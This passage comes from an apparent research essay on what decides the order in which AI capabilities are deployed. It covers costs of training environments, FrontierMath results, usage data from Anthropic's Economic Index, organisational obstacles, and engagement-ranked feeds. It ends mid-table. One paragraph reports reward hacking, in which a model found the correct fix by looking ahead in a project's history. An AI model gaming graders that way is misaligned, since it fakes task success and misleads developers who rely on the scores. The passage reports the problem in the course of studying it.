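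A replica can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each task and a $300,000 replica adds $1,500. The expensive replica therefore makes sense for software that many customers use at work. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas to train an agent to use a browser.

Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and training on all of them would cost about $2.4 billion by Mechanize's estimate. Barber and Denain also give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Task purchases are therefore a small part of total spending, and a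 laboratory's division of computing between fields would be better evidence of its priorities.

### The price of keeping a task from rivals

Laboratories can buy environments exclusively or share them with other customers. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a shared one. If a shared task costs $1,000, a laboratory might pay an extra $3,000 to $4,000 to keep it from its rivals.

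The extra payment for exclusivity is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because the laboratory gets the same training task either way. But laboratories might also pay it to protect secrets, since a supplier that sells the same tasks to everyone reveals what its customers are working on. The seller may also charge more to replace the sales it gives up, though laboratories must still think exclusivity is worth the price.

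Under the ranking rule, exclusivity would affect the order of deployment only if laboratories valued it more in some fields than in others. The interviews don't compare fields. Researchers could fill this gap by asking suppliers how often customers demand exclusive rights to coding, legal and medical tasks, and how much more they pay in each case.

### From mathematics to office work

Developers started with mathematics and coding. Barber and Denain say that OpenAI's o1, an early "thinking" model, learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Kourabi and Patel explain that training started with mathematics because it was easy to grade. A mathematics problem often needs only a question and an answer, with no environment.

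By early 2026, demand was moving towards office work, such as filing expenses, updating customer records and making spreadsheets. One founder said that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and thought office tasks were both. For instance, a grader can compare a finished spreadsheet with a reference solution. Coding was still a major source of demand, but one interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Another pointed out that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but training on them doesn't improve other skills as much.

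Neither ease of checking nor market size alone easily explains this sequence. Mathematics remained easy to check as interest in it fell, and office work was always a much larger market than mathematics. The best explanation is that laboratories began with the work that was easiest to check and moved to more valuable work once they could make it checkable.

Developers pay to make professional work checkable. According to Kourabi and Patel, finance professionals, doctors and lawyers design tasks and write solutions, and often scoring guides too. Spending has also grown on photography, music and design, where no automatic test can settle which answer is best. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the same range in public research, where one benchmark checks programs by running tests and another uses a model to score presentations against a checklist.

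Benchmark counts are a poor guide to laboratories' interests, as legal work shows. It made up only 0.3% of the examples in the audit, but laboratories were hiring lawyers to create tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* included a testimonial from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, saying that the model was significantly better at complex legal tasks. The testimonial is marketing and doesn't prove that the model is good at law, but it shows that OpenAI wanted legal customers.

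Biology is a harder case because experiments are slow and expensive. Kourabi and Patel estimate that one experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, and many take days. A model can attempt a programming task 64 times at trivial cost, whereas 64 experiments at $500 each would cost $32,000. OpenAI and Anthropic still invest in biology because of the potential revenue. OpenAI has connected a model to a system that runs experiments and returns the results, while Anthropic has concentrated first on documents, data and approvals, which a computer can handle without a laboratory.

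### Tasks that a model can learn from

Even if customers would pay for a model that can do a task, a laboratory may not be able to train one. Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always completes. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128.

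The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. A model that tries 64 times has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once if *p* is 2%, but only about a 6% chance if *p* is 0.1%, in which case most of the computing is wasted. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one.

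Money can therefore reduce the influence of technical difficulty but not remove it. A laboratory that wants a lucrative capability far beyond what its current model can do has to train the model on easier tasks first or reward partial progress. Both methods take time and require someone to know which steps lead towards the goal.

The graders also have to be hard to cheat. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, as a leading concern. In one kind of programming task, a model could look ahead in the project's history and find the correct fix. Suppliers said they needed many rounds of revision to prevent this, and that managing and checking the work of task writers was harder than finding experts. Even laboratories that can afford many tasks can't always get good ones quickly.

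### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is close to the "easy but unprofitable" case in which the two explanations make different predictions. "Easy" here means easy to check, since the problems themselves can be extremely hard. The market is small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians* lists 34,600 jobs in the United States in 2024, with median pay of $104,350. That is roughly $3.6 billion a year in total pay, less than a fifth of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. The market for mathematical skill also includes engineers, scientists and students, but few of them need research-level proofs.

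FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written by mathematicians. The hardest problems, called Tier 4, can take experts weeks to solve. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and another program checks the answer. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best Tier 4 score was about 5% at launch in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra had since reached 97.6%.

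Scores rose quickly in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later score of 38%. The next two scores, in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, come from a corrected set of problems.

| Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
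| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The correction explains some of the increase, but not most of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 were private problems that no model could have got right on the old set, only 29 of the 48 private problems were sound. The launch score of two or three correct answers would then have been at most about 10%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about 62%. The corrections could therefore account for much of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, but not for the rise from the launch score to nearly 100%.

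OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. This access is unlikely to be the main cause of its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set.

A capability with a small direct market improved greatly in 14 months, and developers included it in products that anyone could buy. This supports difficulty, rather than profit, as the explanation for which capabilities are deployed first. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints on the main online archive acknowledged using AI by August 2026, up from 4% in April.

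Competition also played a part. FrontierMath scores are ranked publicly, and a laboratory's standing with customers, investors and potential staff may depend on them. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the evaluation as highly time-sensitive. Eight of the 48 problems ran into technical errors, which Epoch AI mostly counted as wrong answers, and Grok 4 scored 2%. xAI's decision to pay for a rushed test suggests that it considered the result commercially relevant.

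Laboratories also say mathematics is useful beyond its own market. When its systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind said advanced mathematical reasoning could open up new areas of science and technology. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI presents the FrontierMath result and the model's help with long-unsolved problems as evidence of the model's general ability. If skill in mathematics carries over to science or programming, the 34,600 jobs greatly understate its value to a laboratory. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the founder said mathematics tasks transfer less well than others.

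A task can be hard even when its answers are easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, checks each answer. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of the conjectures (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem. The checking is as reliable as on Tier 4, so the difference in scores must come from how hard the proofs are to find.

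### Coding as a test case

Coding is a poor test of the two explanations because it fits both. Kourabi and Patel report that coding environments are in higher demand than any other kind, and believe companies have bought failed start-ups to get their private code.

Coding also has an unusually cheap supply of tasks. Public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, include records of past fixes and the tests that confirmed them. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that starts with 450,000 proposed changes. It keeps a change only if it makes at least one failing test pass, breaks nothing that worked before, and meets other conditions, such as having a clear description. About 21,300 tasks remain, or roughly 5%. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $1,000 each, that many expert-written tasks would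 have cost almost $25 million.

Programming has a larger public archive of finished work with built-in checks than any other profession. Lawyers keep most contracts private, and a contract doesn't come with a program that tests it. This supports the view that technical difficulty decides which capabilities are deployed first, although one researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that some programs that pass the tests are better designed than others.

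Coding ability is also useful inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This suggests that Claude saves the company's engineers time, although Anthropic measured the figure itself, and Claude's share of the work may be smaller because people may still plan and review the code.

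That saving can justify a lot of training. Suppose a laboratory pays 1,000 engineers $500,000 a year each, and a better model saves 10% of their time. That time is worth $50 million a year, enough to pay for 25,000 tasks at $2,000 each, about as many as DeepSeek used. A legal model offers no comparable benefit, since laboratories employ few lawyers. Kourabi and Patel say that all the laboratories are trying to automate AI research, and that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. Such a system would speed up work on every other capability, so the race to build it is also a reason to put coding first.

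### Laboratories with different priorities

Laboratories differ in how they prioritise mathematics and software engineering. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had optimised less for competition problems in mathematics and computer science and more for the tasks businesses use models for. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models were better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general ability would suggest. This pattern matches the company's stated commercial priority.

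The effect is fairly small. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a software engineering score of 164, against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, although Astra led on general ability and had the highest mathematics score recorded. Epoch AI estimates that the best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If software engineering scores rise at a similar rate, a three-point gap equals two or three months of progress.

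Different priorities seem to change the order by months rather than years. Anthropic's models also improved at mathematics, from below 10% on Tier 4 for Opus 4.5 to 88% for Fable 5. This fits the difficulty explanation well, because similar methods gave rival companies similar abilities at about the same time. But the small gaps don't settle the question, because competition could also produce them if each company copies what its rivals do well.

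### What internal budgets would show

Laboratories' internal spending records could distinguish between the explanations better than any public source. The most useful records would show, for each field and quarter, how much a laboratory spent on tasks, staff and computing, and how often its model succeeded before the spending began. They would also include the revenue forecasts managers saw when making each decision, since later forecasts would reflect what had already succeeded.

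| Record | If difficulty decides | If competition decides |
|---|---|---|
| Spending after a rival launches a product | Little change between fields | A shift towards the rival's field |
| Two fields with equal success rates but different revenue forecasts | Similar release dates | Earlier release in the more lucrative field |
| Projects that managers rejected | Mostly those with low success rates or unreliable graders | Mostly those with small markets or no rivals |

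Rejected projects matter most because there is almost no public evidence about them. Profitable projects are harder to interpret because a monopolist would fund them too. The clearest sign of competition would be a developer changing its spending in the weeks after a rival's launch, while the forecast size of the market and the model's success rate stayed the same.

Pre-training improves performance in many fields at once, so no accounting rule can divide its cost between them. Researchers could still compare what laboratories spent on particular fields, including spending on environments, expert contractors and computing for reinforcement learning.

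## Which feasible tasks AI is used for

A developer's spending on training reflects which skills it hopes to sell, but customers may not use them. To study use, researchers compare records of it with estimates of what AI models could do. Anthropic has published such records since 2025, but only for its own Claude models. If technical difficulty were the only obstacle, people would use AI for most of the tasks it can do.

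### Matching conversations to tasks

Anthropic calls its series of usage reports the Economic Index. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, the September 2025 edition, worked in three steps:

1. They drew two random samples from August 2025. One held a million conversations on the chat service Claude.ai. The other held a million exchanges with business customers, who connect Claude to their own software through an application programming interface (API).
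2. A language model matched each exchange to a task in O\*NET, the catalogue of occupations that Wang and colleagues used in their audit of benchmarks.
3. The model judged whether the user had handed over the task, which counts as automation, or had worked on it with Claude, which counts as augmentation.

Anthropic decides which tasks are feasible using ratings by people and GPT-4, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A job's theoretical exposure is the average score of its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

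Observed exposure, a measure Anthropic introduced in 2026, counts a feasible task only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gives automated use full weight and augmentation half weight. The table shows both measures for an invented office job with four tasks that take equal time.

| Task | Feasibility score | Use of Claude | Adds to theoretical exposure | Adds to observed exposure |
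|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 1 | Automated | 25 points | 25 points |
| Drafting letters | 1 | Augmentation | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| Approving refunds | 1 | None | 25 points | 0 |
| Greeting visitors | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole job** | | | **75%** | **37.5%** |

### Feasible but unused

In its labour-market study of March 2026, Anthropic compared the ratings with the use recorded in four editions of the Index. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had considered feasible accounted for 97% of use, with 68% on tasks scored 1 and about 29% on tasks scored 0.5. Tasks scored 0 accounted for the other 3%.

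This supports the difficulty explanation, because people rarely use AI where it doesn't work. The ratings date from early 2023, before developers spent heavily on coding environments, so they don't simply reflect which skills later received the most money.

However, the competition explanation predicts much the same figure, since few customers would pay for a tool that can't do the job. The mix of users also raises the figure. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude.ai use in August 2025, and nearly all of them are feasible, so this share of use would have fallen almost entirely on feasible tasks whichever ones programmers chose.

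A task has to be feasible before people will use AI for it, but much feasible work hardly appears in usage records. In computing and mathematics, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%, even though AI models have had the most training and the most customers in that field.

Part of the gap comes from how Anthropic measures use. Because augmentation counts for half, an observed exposure of 33% could mean that people use Claude for anything from a third to two thirds of the work, though even two thirds would leave a large gap. Programmers' use of rival models isn't counted. Observed exposure also varies within the field, and is 75% for computer programmers.

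Anthropic suggests several reasons why some feasible tasks did not appear in the records, including weak models, legal constraints, and the need for particular software or for a person to check the result. One such task was authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. A model could handle the text easily, but a mistake could harm a patient, and the law restricts who may authorise a prescription.

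Eloundou and colleagues based their ratings on the language models of early 2023, which couldn't work on a computer for hours without help. Some tasks they scored 0 have probably become feasible since then, so the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for may be larger than the study found.

### Missing features

Some feasible tasks are missing from usage records because the developer hasn't released a feature they need. Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025 and a research mode in April. Appel and colleagues found that between early 2025 and August, the share of use that involved searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%, and the share for internet and library research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%. The models also improved over those months, but 16-fold and 90-fold increases in exactly these tasks suggest that the new features caused most of the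 growth.

The form of a product also matters. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compared ordinary Claude conversations with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work on files with little supervision. Someone writing a blog post in a conversation typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while a typical Claude Code user gave a single instruction. On a five-point scale of how much the model decided for itself, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher even when both products ran on Anthropic's Sonnet models. People who choose Claude Code may prefer to delegate, so the product might not explain the whole difference.

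In both cases, what the developer chose to build affected use. Competition could therefore affect the order of deployment, since a company can choose to release web search before a legal tool. But neither comparison shows whether Anthropic was responding to rivals.

### What business customers pay for

API customers pay for the amount of text that Claude reads and writes, so some tasks cost more than others. Appel and colleagues found that businesses tended to use Claude more for expensive tasks, which suggests that price doesn't decide what they automate. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet they made up 44% of API use. Across broad fields of work, a 1% higher cost went with about 3% more use.

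Because costly tasks might be popular for other reasons, Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same field and adjusted for how people worked with Claude. In that comparison, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. At that rate, halving the cost of a task would increase its use by only about 22%. They conclude that what the model can do and how much the automated work is worth matter more to businesses than price.

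That conclusion doesn't settle whether difficulty or commercial incentive matters more, because it involves both capability, which reflects technical difficulty, and economic value, which is a commercial incentive. Among the factors in the ranking rule, it makes running costs a less likely explanation for the order of deployment, but revenue and development costs could still explain it. Appel and colleagues also point out that they compared tasks, not sellers. A business that would readily switch to a cheaper rival could therefore look indifferent to price in this analysis. The sample would also leave out tasks that are too expensive to be worth automating.

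Cost and value are also hard to separate because difficult work is often well paid. The June 2026 edition reports that marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, and that conversations about the managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as much text. In one exception, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as much text.

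Use is concentrated in a few tasks. The least used 80% of task categories accounted for only 10.5% of API use and 12.7% of use on Claude.ai. In January 2026, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common, mostly related to coding, made up 24% of conversations. Appel and colleagues think code generation dominates because the models are good at it, few obstacles prevent its use and employees can start quickly. They add that some tasks, such as debugging software, are simply much more common than others.

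### One company's customers

Claude's users are not typical workers. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. About 30% of these people worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Coding is also prominent partly because Anthropic focuses on business tasks. ChatGPT or Gemini records might show a different mix of tasks.

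Matching conversations to tasks is another source of error, because the model that does it is given the conversation but not the person's job. Managers made up 23% of the people surveyed, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers often use Claude for other work. The results also depend on which model classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues used an older version of Claude to classify the same August 2025 conversations, the share classified as automated use fell from 49% to 45%.

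A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking workers directly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey of Americans to measure adoption task by task. Ratings of what AI could do explained some of the variation in adoption, but far from all of it. The paper also found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into activities that many occupations share.

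The study's most useful finding is that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted AI, so many users and non-users were doing very similar work. Neither the technical difficulty of a task nor competition between developers easily explains this difference in adoption, since workers with the same task can buy the same products. The reason must lie partly with the workers or their employers.

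None of these studies randomly varied the price, the model or the competition, so their results are correlations. People may use Claude for coding because it is good at coding, or Anthropic may have made it good at coding because people were already using it for that.

### Whole projects

AI that doubles a worker's speed may not be able to do the work alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete entire freelance projects. It used 240 projects that professionals had already finished, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and all 240 together were worth about $144,000.

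Each agent received the client's brief and any files the professional had worked from. Trained graders compared its work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. People did the grading because the deliverables included dozens of file types and detailed checklists missed failures a client would notice, especially in design.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. In October 2025, the obstacle was that agents couldn't do the work well enough, not a lack of demand, since customers had paid for most of this kind of work. This supports the difficulty explanation and suggests that a high feasibility score doesn't mean AI can replace the worker.

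Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that were hard to assess on their grading website, including back-end programming, so their sample left out some of the work agents do best. This is also an early result in a field that changes quickly, as the FrontierMath scores show, and Mazeika and colleagues could already see newer agents improving on older ones. The 2.5% is best treated as a starting point for measuring progress.

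### Organisational difficulty

The Remote Labor Index made its projects easier in one respect by giving every agent the information it needed and letting it work alone. Employees often have to find the information, get permission and wait for colleagues. Barres and colleagues describe this organisational difficulty, which arises when the goal, the inputs or the authority to act are missing at the start. In one of their examples, a nurse gives a routine dose of medicine, which is a simple task, but first a physician has to order the drug and a pharmacist has to check it.

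They describe six features of a workplace that can create this difficulty:

- dependence on other people's work
- information spread between people and systems
- rules about who can decide
- deadlines and the order of steps
- conflicting interests
- conditions that change while the work is under way

Few of the benchmarks that Barres and colleagues examined cover any of these features. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the papers describing the benchmarks and support each finding with a quotation. About 60% of the papers mentioned at least one feature, but only 16% measured how well AI models handled it. Only four benchmarks required knowledge held by coworkers. Coverage is improving. Of the benchmarks published in 2026, 33% included at least one feature, compared with one of the 49 published before 2023. But the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, two of the best-known tests of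 paid work, included none.

These results concern benchmarks, so they don't show that organisational difficulty keeps companies from using AI. The evidence for that is less systematic. Barres and colleagues cite a customer-service benchmark on which success fell substantially when the agent had to guide a user through the steps instead of acting alone. Missing information also appears to be a problem. In API records, Appel and colleagues found that tasks with twice as much input had only about 30% more output, so customers had to supply much more context to get longer work from the model. A programmer can point Claude to a complete code repository, but the facts needed for a sales strategy may be in several people's heads.

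Companies that have adopted AI describe similar obstacles. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Both studies come from a company that sells AI, and neither includes a comparison group.

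Organisational difficulty is best treated as a third explanation, because what reduces it differs from what reduces technical difficulty or strengthens commercial incentives:

| Main obstacle | What would increase use | Where use would differ most |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Better models | Between easy and hard tasks |
| Weak commercial incentive | A larger market or a rival's launch | Between profitable and unprofitable tasks |
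| Organisational difficulty | Better records, clearer permissions, redesigned jobs | Between employers whose staff do the same task |

The survey by Bick and colleagues fits the last row, since workers with similar tasks differed a lot in whether they used AI. It doesn't prove the point, because some workers may dislike the tools or not know about them.

In the ranking rule, organisational difficulty mostly reduces expected revenue, *R*, because customers pay less for a system if they must also spend money reorganising their records and retraining staff. A developer who foresees this can first release something easier to adopt, such as an assistant that one person can use without anyone's approval. Organisational difficulty can therefore affect the order in which capabilities are deployed, but it probably has a greater effect on the order in which they are used.

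### Easy for people, hard for machines

Feasibility ratings become outdated as models improve, so Schaal (2025) tried to measure something more permanent. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks which are easy for people are often hard for machines. One explanation is that evolution has had a very long time to perfect seeing and moving, so nearly everyone does them well, while mathematics is recent and people differ enormously in how good they are at it. Large differences between people may therefore be a sign that a task is relatively easy for a machine.

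Schaal combined this sign with three others: how much training data exists, how little the task depends on knowledge that people can't put into words, and how small an advantage the human brain has over a neural network. Three language models scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each factor, and he averaged the scores. Management, the sciences and other technical occupations came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

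The index matches much of how AI has been used. Programmers use AI heavily, while roofers and mechanics hardly appear in Claude's records. The index's correlation with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues is 0.72, so the two share about half of their variation.

Management is the exception, because it was among the most exposed groups in Schaal's index but its share of Claude.ai use fell from 5% to 3% between the first Economic Index and August 2025. The benchmark audit also found few management tasks. Organisational difficulty is a plausible reason, because much of a manager's work is getting information and agreement from other people. In Anthropic's survey, people with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned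 judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations.

Schaal's scores are ratings by language models, and he didn't test them against actual use. One of the three models rated nearly every job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, which suggests that its ratings were partly based on the title. The models' instructions also gave debugging software as an example of a task with plenty of data, which may have raised the scores for technical jobs.

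A more serious problem for the difficulty explanation is that older forecasts conflict with newer ones. Schaal's index correlates negatively with three well-known indices from before large language models, so jobs that researchers once considered most exposed to AI now tend to rank lower. Difficulty may still have determined the order in which capabilities arrived, but experts couldn't reliably judge it in advance. If tasks are classed as hard only after AI has failed at them, the difficulty explanation would fit any order.

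In the Anthropic survey, respondents in highly exposed and less exposed jobs expected about the same increase over the next 12 months in the share of their tasks that AI could do. If later data confirm this forecast, AI will have improved in many occupations at once, and the ranking of occupations by exposure will have hardly changed. That would fit the difficulty explanation better than one in which competing companies suddenly redirect their efforts to a rival's market.

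### What workers want to hand over

The measures so far cover what AI can do and what customers pay for, but workers' wishes could also affect which tasks people use AI for. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation.

The team chose occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages, and then wrote 130 tasks in 35 occupations. Reporters, for instance, most wanted help checking facts against several sources, so one task requires an agent to compare water-quality records from different years with official guidance. GDPval's task for reporters instead supplies the sources and requires an edited article.

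On the harder half of the tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 45.9%. It scored lowest on management tasks (38.8%) and highest on arts tasks (64.2%). Each group contains few tasks, so these differences are uncertain. The scoring is strict, because an answer earns credit for a line of reasoning only if every step in it is correct.

JobBench shows that workers want help with some tasks that AI systems still do unreliably. Developers would presumably have given those tasks more attention if workers' wishes decided which capabilities came first, but a worker who wants help with fact-checking may have no say in which software the employer buys. The benchmark also can't separate workers' wishes from commercial value, because the team chose occupations that scored highly on both.

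WorkBank and the Economic Index both use O\*NET tasks, so researchers could compare tasks that are equally feasible and equally well paid, but that workers are not equally keen to hand over to AI. If people used AI more for the tasks they were keener to hand over, that would suggest workers' preferences matter as well as difficulty and profit. If use didn't differ, employers' priorities or the products on offer would be more likely to explain which feasible tasks AI is used for.

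## Products trained on simple measures of user response

Developers rarely hear what workers would like AI to do, but they constantly receive data on what people click, watch and rate. Recommendation feeds, which choose the posts or videos each person sees, are trained on this data, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was trained partly on users' ratings of its answers. Their histories help explain why a company chooses a particular training signal, a question the economic models mostly leave out.

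### How a feed ranks posts

A feed that ranks by engagement first gathers the posts it could show someone. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely that person is to respond to each post in various ways, such as liking it or commenting. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

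The weights matter a great deal. Facebook used a points system to measure the success of its 2018 ranking, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents. A like was worth one point, a reshare without text five and a significant comment 30. The table applies those points to two posts with invented probabilities.

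| Post | Like | Reshare without text | Significant comment | Expected responses | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Angry political post | 5% | 3% | 4% | 0.12 | 1.40 |

A system that counted all responses equally would put the photo first, but one that maximised Facebook's points would put the political post first, even if nobody at the company wanted to promote anger.

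Engagement is an unusually convenient training signal because every visit produces new examples that the company doesn't have to pay anyone to label. It meets most of Wei's conditions for an easily verified task, except that a click may be weak evidence that the person was glad to see the post. YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, about 14 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But feeds also bring in advertising revenue, so either competition or technical difficulty could explain why they were deployed early.

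### From clicks to surveys at YouTube

YouTube's early recommendations treated a click as a sign that the viewer would like the video. This rewarded misleading titles and pictures. In YouTube's own example, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on one video after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about it. In 2012 the company also began using how long people watched each video, and views immediately fell by 20%.

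YouTube lost less from the change than the fall in views suggests. In a post explaining the switch, it reported that total viewing time rose immediately and said that more viewing gave video creators more opportunities to earn money. It also compared itself with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day. Competition for people's time was therefore a reason to replace the cruder measure, views.

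Watch time had a weakness too, since people sometimes stay up late watching videos and regret it. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings and set aside some real answers to check the predictions.

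Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, and had since adopted two internal metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time". The company had added better measures but still used total time. Click rates and watch time were still important in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal.

Satisfaction is also only a proxy for quality, because a viewer may be delighted with a video claiming the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore uses human evaluators to judge quality and trains a model to copy their judgements. YouTube says that when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that is right, the more complicated objective was also better for business, but outsiders can't check the figure.

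### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook was losing engagement when it changed its ranking. Comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and employees feared people would eventually stop using the site. Metz, reporting for CNN Business, also saw internal documents that linked the decline to the new ranking.

Facebook gave a different explanation in public. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers, and demote posts that goaded people into commenting. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

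The two explanations are compatible. Facebook had already given up some viewing time. According to Facebook (2018), changes in late 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, cut use by about 50 million hours a day. That was about 5% of the total, or two minutes per daily user. WGBH (2018) reported that the number of daily users still rose slightly, from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion.

Tests in August 2018 suggested that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. But many users the company surveyed that summer thought their feeds had become worse. Its researchers also found a lot of misinformation and violent content among reshared posts. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of the party's posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's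 big algorithm change* (2019) reported outside data showing high engagement and more prominence for divisive topics.

One of several remedies that employees proposed was to remove a boost for posts that people were likely to pass on through long chains of reshares. In early tests on civic and health posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was the measure that the ranking maximised. Facebook did not say until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts.

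### What Twitter's users preferred

The evidence on YouTube and Facebook comes mostly from the companies or their leaked documents. Milli and colleagues instead audited Twitter from outside. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets mixed together in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

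Each person judged both sets of tweets, so differences between people can't explain the results. The researchers also registered their main hypotheses in advance. The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
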